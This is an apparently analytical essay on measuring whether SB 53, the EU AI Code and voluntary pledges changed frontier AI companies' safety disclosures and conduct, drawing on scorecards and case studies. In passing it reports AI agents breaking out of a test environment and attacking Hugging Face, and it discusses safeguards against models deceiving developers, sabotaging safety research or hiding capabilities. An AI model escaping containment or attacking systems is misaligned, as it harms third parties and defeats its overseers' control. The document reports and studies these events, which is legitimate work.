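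The laws also came close together. The EU's duties began five months before SB 53's, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the same day that Anthropic published its California framework. The largest American developers that signed the EU Code are also subject to SB 53. If one of them published better system cards in early 2026, it could have been responding to the EU's rules or SB 53, preparing for the RAISE Act, or doing what it would have done anyway.

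Models grew more capable over the same months, which created new ways to fail. A model that only answers questions cannot break out of a test environment and attack another company's computers, so the risk of that failure was close to zero in 2023. A rise in such incidents after January 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence about the effect of SB 53.

There is also good reason to expect the law to have little effect on publication. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg Law that the companies "are basically already doing these things". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reaches much the same conclusion, but refers more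 cautiously to practices that companies "already claim to follow". If nine out of ten covered companies had a framework before the law, the law could add at most one. The Legislature did see room for more consistent reports, since it also found that not all developers were providing enough information.

Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. Anthropic supported the law, so it has an interest in saying this, but the argument is reasonable. If it is right, the law's main benefit is preventing a decline. A graph of published frameworks would then stay flat, and we could not use it to distinguish a fully effective law from one that did nothing.

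### Better comparisons, and the data they need

Following the same company over time at least removes the fixed differences between companies, such as some promising far more than others. Zhu has released a corpus that makes this possible for the wording of promises. It contains the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, except three that Zhu could not retrieve, but only seven companies have two or more labelled versions to compare. Zhu divided eight revisions at 1 January 2026, three before and five after, and made no causal claim from them. Zhu was right to make none, because eight revisions can be divided into groups of three and five in only 56 ways, so even the most one-sided pattern possible would turn up by chance once in 56 tries.

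Anthropic's documents also change over time. The company now keeps one framework for legal compliance and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so an analyst has to follow promises from one document to the other. It has since removed the three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the site where it publishes the current one.

Tracking one company over time cannot show what it would have done without the law. To estimate this, economists often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group the law does not cover from the change in a group it does. In an invented example, covered companies published system cards on time for 60% of releases in 2025 and 80% in 2026, while uncovered companies went from 50% to 55%. The covered group improved by 20 percentage points and the uncovered group by 5, so the estimated effect of the law is 15 points.

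This estimate is right only if the covered companies would have improved by the same 5 points without the law, and if the law had not already affected them in 2025. Fenaroli gives the correction when either condition fails:

true effect = measured effect + effect of early preparation − difference in underlying trends

If preparation had already raised the covered group's 2025 figure by 10 points, the true effect is 25 points. If public pressure on the biggest companies would have made them improve by 10 points more than the others anyway, the true effect is 5 points. The figures from before the law cannot distinguish early preparation from a difference in trends, because both make the covered companies pull ahead before the start date. Fenaroli proves that, unless the researcher can put some limit on how large these two influences are, the data are compatible with any effect, positive or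 negative.

Matching trends before the law would not be enough to show that the law caused a later difference, either. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from other economists: boys and girls grow at about the same pace until 13 and then diverge, but bar mitzvahs don't make boys taller. The paper recommends reporting how far the trends would have to diverge for reasons other than the law, compared with their largest divergence before it, to overturn the result. This requires a reasonably long history, but company frameworks go back only to September 2023.

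This method is hard to apply to SB 53 because the law's full duties fall on only a handful of companies. Accidents usually average out over many units, but a reorganisation at one of five companies will not. Roth and colleagues describe ways round this when the comparison group is large, as when a policy affects three American states and not the other 47. Frontier AI has no such group. The uncovered developers are smaller, mostly build weaker models and may copy what the leaders publish. If they do, the law affects them too and the comparison understates its effect.

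Data on the wider field are also thin. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 cards attached to uploads on Hugging Face that mentioned the EU's AI Act. Of these, 1,128 contained mostly short statements about who was responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone complied. The study took a single snapshot of English-language cards up to 3 September 2026, so it provides a baseline for a later study but cannot show a trend.

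Comparing companies that signed the EU Code with those that refused has the advantage that the refusers include a company as large as Meta. But companies chose whether to sign, and signing required the least change from those that already followed most of the Code's provisions. If those companies were also improving faster, that earlier trend would look like an effect of the Code. Meta was still bound by the Act, so the comparison can measure only what the Code adds to the Act, not the Act's own effect. The comparison also avoids interference from SB 53 only from August to December 2025, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

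Roth and colleagues explain that a clean comparison sets companies already under a rule against companies that the rule has not yet reached. That comparison is hard to make here because California's full duties reached all the large developers on the same day, and New York's will mostly reach the same companies a year later. The best available comparison is between models from the same company. The EU gave models already on the market a later deadline, so one company may have some models under the duties and others still outside them. But a company would probably document its newest model more carefully whatever the law required.

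| Comparison | Data it needs | Whether the data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Same company before and after | Dated versions of every safety document, a list of releases, and dated conduct | Mostly for the documents, in Zhu's corpus; no full record of conduct |
| Covered against uncovered developers | Which models exceed the computing threshold, and several years of the same records for both groups | No public list of models above the threshold; no repeated records for smaller developers |
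| Code signatories against refusers | Dates and contents of safety reports from both groups | The list of signatories is public; the reports go to the AI Office |
| Different start dates | Documents for each model and incident reports, by company and date | Officials hold the incident reports; California will publish only anonymised totals |

Even those totals will be hard to use at first, because nobody counted critical safety incidents under the same definition before 2026.

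### Publication, breaches and enforcement

People often conflate three claims about these laws, each of which needs its own evidence: that the laws made companies publish more, that they made companies break fewer promises, and that enforcement works better than self-regulation.

The claim about publication is the easiest to test, since anyone can check whether a document exists and when it appeared. The leading companies already published most of what SB 53 requires, so any gain should appear mainly among companies that used to publish late or not at all. A system card published on time may still contain very little, so an analyst would also have to grade its contents.

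Testing the claim about breaches requires all three terms of the identity, and more publication makes them harder to measure. Each new document adds promises that a company can break and gives outsiders more to check its conduct against, so recorded breaches could rise because a law succeeded in making companies publish. A company can also lower the count of breaches by rewriting its promises, so an analyst has to count weakenings too, and compare conduct with the wording in force both before and after the law.

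The claim that enforcement works better than self-regulation is the hardest to test, because the test requires differences in enforcement, not just a law. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied such differences for pollution rules and found that an additional fine raised compliance substantially more than an additional inspection did. They detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. Researchers can make such an estimate only where a regulator has inspected and fined often enough for them to compare compliance at different levels of each. As of December 2026, no regulator had held the power to fine a frontier developer under these laws for a full year.

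SB 53 also leaves self-regulation in place, since companies still write the frameworks that the state enforces. If companies kept their promises better in 2026, it might be because they feared fines, bad publicity or reports from their newly protected employees, and a lower number of breaches would not show which.

The EU may offer the best chance to isolate the effect of fines, because its duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them. An improvement after that power began on 2 August 2026 would suggest the fines mattered. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, which gave every developer another reason to be more careful.

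## Scorecards repeated over the years

Several groups have graded AI companies on safety or openness, some more than once. These scorecards are the closest available substitute for the repeated measurements needed to test the effects of SB 53 or the EU Code. They can't yet provide that test, mainly because the groups changed the questions, companies and graders between editions.

### Grading the White House promises

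*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to grade the promises of 2023. It splits the eight promises into 30 indicators, each worded as a phrase from the commitments. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise. The study covered 16 signatories and documents published up to 31 December 2024, a year before SB 53 took effect.

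The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six places went to the companies that signed in July 2023, all but Inflection, and each scored at least 60%. Apple did not sign until July 2024.

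Signing early probably did not make the difference. Those six companies are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and big companies have more staff to write and publish documents. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the first group had seventeen. The later signatories also agreed to a different scope, since the July wording covered models more powerful than the industry's best and the September wording covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Some signatories barely develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them.

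The researchers also searched for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it did before signing. The scores therefore reflect what companies had put on record by the end of 2024 and cannot show whether the promises changed anything.

### Whether silence counts as a broken promise

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence therefore got the same score as a company that ignored it.

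Graders have a reasonable case for counting unanswered questions against a company. The companies publicized their safety commitments and say they support transparency. They also control their own scores, because they decide what to publish. If graders skipped unanswered questions, companies would score best by publishing only good news.

Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so the zeros, which make up roughly 225 of the study's 480 scores, mix broken promises with kept promises that nobody documented. Wang and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. A company may say little about how it protects model weights because the details would help a thief, and it may lack the right to reveal what it has shared with governments or other companies. A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents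 and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, found that 8 of the 13 companies it graded had disclosed how they protect model weights from theft. It attributes the better result to some companies making new disclosures for the index. The two studies graded different sets of companies and asked different questions, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, at least some of the earlier zeros probably reflected a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of protection.

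When a company discloses nothing, a score of zero shows a shortfall only if the company had promised to publish. For other promises, the zero means only that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept them. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so silence about some practices that companies had not promised to disclose is now a shortfall too. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study with documents from 2026, scores could rise simply because companies had written down what they already did.

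### Grading the frameworks as texts

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These low scores show how far the frameworks are from what a nuclear operator might write. Most of the companies never promised to meet that standard, so a low score is not a shortfall in the sense used here. It is more useful to compare the frameworks with the best that any of the companies had managed. A framework that combined the highest score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored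 zero on internal audit.

Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has crossed one.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies' frameworks contained, not whether companies followed them. A company can therefore raise its score by promising more. If SB 53's fines lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, their scores will fall even if they behave as before. The team found that some frameworks had already weakened between versions, but it published these scores in December 2025, before California could impose those fines.

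### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running scorecard measures a company's openness with 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from the data behind its main model to how people use that model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the scorecard with a plan to adjust the questions as the field changed, and the researchers revised them thoroughly in 2025.

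| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the evidence | Questions | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies for 7, the researchers for 6 | 100, of which 9 were unchanged | 41 | 95 |

Much of the 2024 rise in the averages came from the new procedure, so the rise and the 2025 fall don't necessarily show companies opening up and then closing again. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each.

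In 2025 the researchers made some questions stricter. A company could previously earn a point for partly describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Fewer companies also took part. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because companies have information about themselves that outsiders can't find.

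Following the same companies removes one of these problems. Five large American developers appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the five | 38 | 50 | 38 |

The average score is back at its 2023 level, but some companies' scores changed a lot. Amazon's more than tripled, while Meta's fell 23 points. The average leaves out the Israeli company AI21 Labs, the only other company in all three editions, whose score rose from 25 to 66. With AI21 Labs included, the average has risen about seven points since 2023.

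Small changes in these scores mean very little. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft scores, and the companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average by 9.7 points. Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's scores each fell by less than that between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had also written its own report in 2024, while in 2025 the researchers wrote it and Anthropic responded to their draft.

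The most convincing evidence that some companies became less open comes from individual answers, which changes in scoring don't affect. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

Most of the questions have little to do with safety commitments. One resembles the White House promise to publish reports on new models. It asks whether a company tested its model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model. Only 4 of the 13 companies earned that point in 2025: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta did not, though all three had signed the White House commitments. Whether any of them broke the promise is unclear, because it covers only models more powerful than the frontier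 and its wording doesn't settle which models those are.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies that had signed the EU Code, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. But the Code came out midway through the 2025 study, and the researchers believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. The signatories were apparently already more open. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code.

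The index may still be useful for testing the EU AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched their 2025 questions to the EU's template for the summary, and companies scored only 15% on average for describing the basic properties of their data. If a later edition keeps those questions and scores rise sharply on training data but not on other topics, the Act would be the obvious explanation.

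### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has also published a repeated scorecard. The first edition was the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Later editions, titled *AI Safety Index*, came out in July 2025, December 2025 (the winter edition) and July 2026.

The method has stayed broadly the same. Institute staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. A panel of outside experts then gives letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute converts the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Their individual grades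 are confidential, so the public cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 27 Nov 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 Nov 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
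| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |
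| Average of the six graded every time | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The six companies in every edition improved by about half a point in the year before SB 53 took effect, then slipped a little in the first edition after it. Part of the early improvement was real, although the scores alone don't show that voluntary commitments worked and the law made things worse. When the first edition came out, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, although all six had promised them at Seoul. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the winter of 2025. Meta's grade for its framework rose from F to D+ over that year, while California had no power to fine it.

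Other parts of the improvement are harder to interpret. After the first edition, the institute dropped or merged many indicators, cutting the total from 42 to 33, and two of the seven reviewers left while one joined. OpenAI declined to support the first edition but answered the second edition's survey in full, and its score rose by 0.78. The institute had cut the grade of companies that ignored the survey by one step in one of the six areas. A step is worth about 0.3 points, or 0.05 in the overall average, so the penalty explains very little of the rise. Answering the survey may have helped OpenAI more by giving reviewers new information.

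The Chinese companies' scores have been particularly unstable. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in December 2025 and lost 0.55 in July 2026. When the institute gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025, it cautioned that it was grading them on self-governance and information-sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Reviewers of the two later editions received an explanation of China's AI rules, which may have raised the grades in December 2025 but can't explain the fall in July 2026.

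### A crude test of SB 53

The last two editions fall on either side of 1 January 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Among the five American developers (counting Google DeepMind with its parent company), Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Among the three Chinese developers, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell and Alibaba Cloud's stayed the same.

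These letter grades are a poor guide to how the scores changed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C after its score dropped by only 0.03 points, and the text of the July 2026 edition still gives it a C+. Alibaba Cloud's grade stayed the same although its score dropped by 0.11. Seven of the eight companies' scores went down, and only Meta's went up.

The table shows the change in score and the grades in the three areas closest to what SB 53 requires. The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

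| Company | Change in overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | -0.01 | B to C+ | C+ to B- | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | -0.03 | B to C+ | C+ (same) | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | -0.07 | C+ (same) | C+ to C | C to B- |
| Meta | +0.22 | D to D+ | D+ to C- | D- to D+ |
| xAI | -0.52 | D to D- | D+ to D | C to D |
| Z.ai | -0.24 | D+ to F | D- (same) | C- to D |
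| Alibaba Cloud | -0.11 | D to F | F to D- | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | -0.55 | D to F | F (same) | C- to D- |

The American companies lost 0.08 points on average and the Chinese companies lost 0.30. Treating the Chinese companies as unaffected by SB 53 gives a difference-in-differences estimate of about 0.22 points in favour of the law. That is roughly two-thirds of a grade step, which seems notable.

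But chance could easily produce a gap this large. There are 56 ways to divide eight companies into a group of five and a group of three, and 14 of them give a gap at least as large in one direction or the other, so arbitrary groups would produce such a result a quarter of the time. Without DeepSeek, whose score varies widely from one edition to the next, the estimate falls to 0.09.

The Chinese companies are also a questionable comparison group. SB 53 defines large developers by computing power and revenue, so a company is not exempt just because it is Chinese. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, and it would face the full duties if it had trained a single model above the computing threshold. China's own rules also change, and there was no reason to expect Chinese developers to follow the same trend as American ones.

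The evidence in the "before" edition ran to 8 November 2025. By then, the EU's duties had applied for three months and companies may already have been preparing for SB 53, so the edition is not a clean baseline. The "after" edition covers only SB 53's first five months.

The grading also changed. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The institute added two indicators on current harms, one for major safety incidents and one for military use, and neither has much to do with SB 53. For the first time, reviewers saw a summary of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law SB 315 require. The institute intended the summary as background, not as grading criteria, but a reviewer who knows that the law requires a framework might give a company less credit for having one. All three Chinese companies fell to an F in risk assessment in the same edition. A stricter panel seems a more likely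 explanation than all three getting worse at once.

Changes in which companies answered the survey further complicate comparisons over time. Meta answered in 2026 after not doing so in the winter, and xAI stopped answering. They were the only American companies whose scores changed by more than 0.1. Meta's rose and xAI's fell, as one would expect if answering the survey helps a company's score.

None of this rules out an effect. Meta used to disclose little, so it had a lot to change, and it improved in all three areas in the table. It refused to sign the EU Code, which makes the Code a less likely explanation. The institute also observed that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but xAI's grade for safety frameworks went down. There could easily be an effect of a tenth or two of a point,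 which would be too small for this index to detect.

Even the headlines about the July 2026 edition were based mostly on findings other than the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic was one of those companies, yet its framework got a higher grade than it had in the winter. The reviewers found the framework the most detailed of the group, and they could credit that detail while criticising the weakened pledge.

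### High grades and actual conduct

Scorecards mostly measure what companies write and disclose. Some of the institute's indicators come closer to measuring conduct, including results on safety benchmarks, the record of serious incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough.

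Companies can also raise their scores by putting more work into their answers. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, and almost all of its answers followed the format of the examples that the researchers had sent out. IBM earned the score by disclosing more than any other company, but the score does not measure how safe its models are.

Rankings depend heavily on what a scorecard measures. OpenAI ranked first of 16 companies on the White House promises, but second to last among the six companies scored in every edition of the transparency index. Both results can be right, because the White House study covered evidence of safety practices, while the index mostly covered data, computing and use.

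The July 2026 AI Safety Index, the latest edition, put OpenAI in the lead on risk assessment, although its C+ matched Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The institute credited OpenAI with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which is the clearest example of the gap between grades and conduct.

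The grade was not necessarily wrong. A company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go badly, and the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Its researchers had also spotted a related weakness in OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which left that period largely unexamined. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing fitted with its internal use of models, so reviewers could not tell whether its rivals were more careful.

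## Individual shortfalls, dated and counted

Unlike scorecard grades, a list of individual cases shows when a company fell short, along with what it had promised, who noticed and how it replied. Fourteen cases from 2023 to 2026 are documented well enough in public to compare, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The list includes only cases that can be tied to a specific promise, so it leaves out some alarming events. In April 2026 an evaluation at Anthropic went wrong and nobody at the company noticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. That was a serious monitoring failure, but it is unclear which promise it broke. The list also omits rewritten frameworks, because weakening a framework is not in itself a shortfall.

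### Two cases from 2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, for use over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

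Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI broke this pledge, because it published neither the total nor a schedule. Spread evenly, the pledge came to 5% of the July 2023 compute stock each year, so a slow start would not have broken it. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, and it was unclear who would receive the rest.

In the other case from 2024, Anthropic admitted in October that it had run some tests three days late and others without the proper techniques. Anthropic reported the lapses itself, so nobody disputes them.

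### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments gave sixteen companies until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from ten of the sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

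Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework ten months after the deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.ai had not. Not counting IBM and Samsung, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks.

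The Midas Project (2025) checked each component of the promise nine days after the deadline and found that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed at least one. Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline, and xAI had published a draft. Ten of the sixteen kept the promise if any published framework counts, but fewer than half did if every component is required.

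Some published frameworks also contained conditions that are not in the Seoul text. Meta limited its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Either company could fully comply with its framework while doing much less than a reader would expect.

Some of the six missing frameworks are clearer shortfalls than others. Inflection had largely stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Mistral later signed the EU Code, so it may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework.

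### Late and missing system cards

In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model. The UK and Republic of Korea governments also recorded a promise at Seoul to "publicly report" what models can do and their limits, but with no deadline. Four releases between January and July 2025 tested these promises.

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI gave paying customers access to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the system card on 25 February.

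Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers had also checked the model.

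OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable reading of the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the current frontier, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, which decided for itself which of its models counted.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

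xAI published its finished safety framework on the same day. Its February draft had promised a revised version within three months, and The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed that deadline. The two documents published that day came 18 days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and xAI had signed the EU Code's safety chapter that summer. The Code may have prompted xAI to finish them, but it requires companies to send full documents only to the AI Office, so public criticism better explains why xAI published them.

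### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to Fortune (2026), Altman announced that it was the first OpenAI model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. High is the lower of the framework's two danger levels. In the model's system card, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

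A High rating requires two kinds of safeguard. One kind stops outsiders from misusing the model. OpenAI described several of these at launch, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions. The other kind protects against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of SB 53.

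OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing test results and the judgement of internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card.

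Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

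OpenAI had admitted to Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It handled uncertainty inconsistently, assuming the model was dangerous in cyber ability because it couldn't rule the danger out, but below the threshold for autonomy because its tests had not shown otherwise. Applying the cautious rule to autonomy as well would have triggered the safeguards.

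Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether the passage in the system card explained its framework or changed it. If the passage only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI complied. If it changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification within 30 days, and a passage in one model's system card may not meet that requirement. The law's good-faith exemption would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public but not of failing to follow its framework.

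The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the July attack on Hugging Face and under unfair competition and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies, which is close to the Midas Project's charge. No court has ruled on what the disputed clause means.

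The July attack made it harder for OpenAI to repeat its defence. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said that models which had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The models involved in July were newer, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

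### Whether OpenAI should have stopped in July

The same attack raised a question about the framework's higher level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

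Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the definition. Johnston also gave the best argument against that reading, which is that the flaws the models exploited may not have covered "all severity levels" and that a more serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system, might be necessary. OpenAI did not answer the question but promised a technical report after its review.

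Under SB 53, OpenAI's promise to halt was probably enforceable by July 2026, if anyone could establish that the model had crossed the threshold for halting. OpenAI did choose what to put in the framework, which Nolan describes as a voluntary commitment.

### Anthropic's August risk report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research.

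METR saw a private version of the report and concluded that the public wording understated the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

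METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that it "looks like" the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

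Anthropic's public sentence was literally true if the factor was 1.97. The complaint is that it sounded more certain than the private analysis. That analysis also gave Anthropic some support, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR's best-known figure is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This alone does not prove the August statement wrong, because it compares the company's pace with its own past, while Benzinga describes Anthropic's figure as a comparison with the same work done without AI. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. October is also three months after the period the August report covered.

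Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but did not concede that the August report was wrong. It based the announcement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

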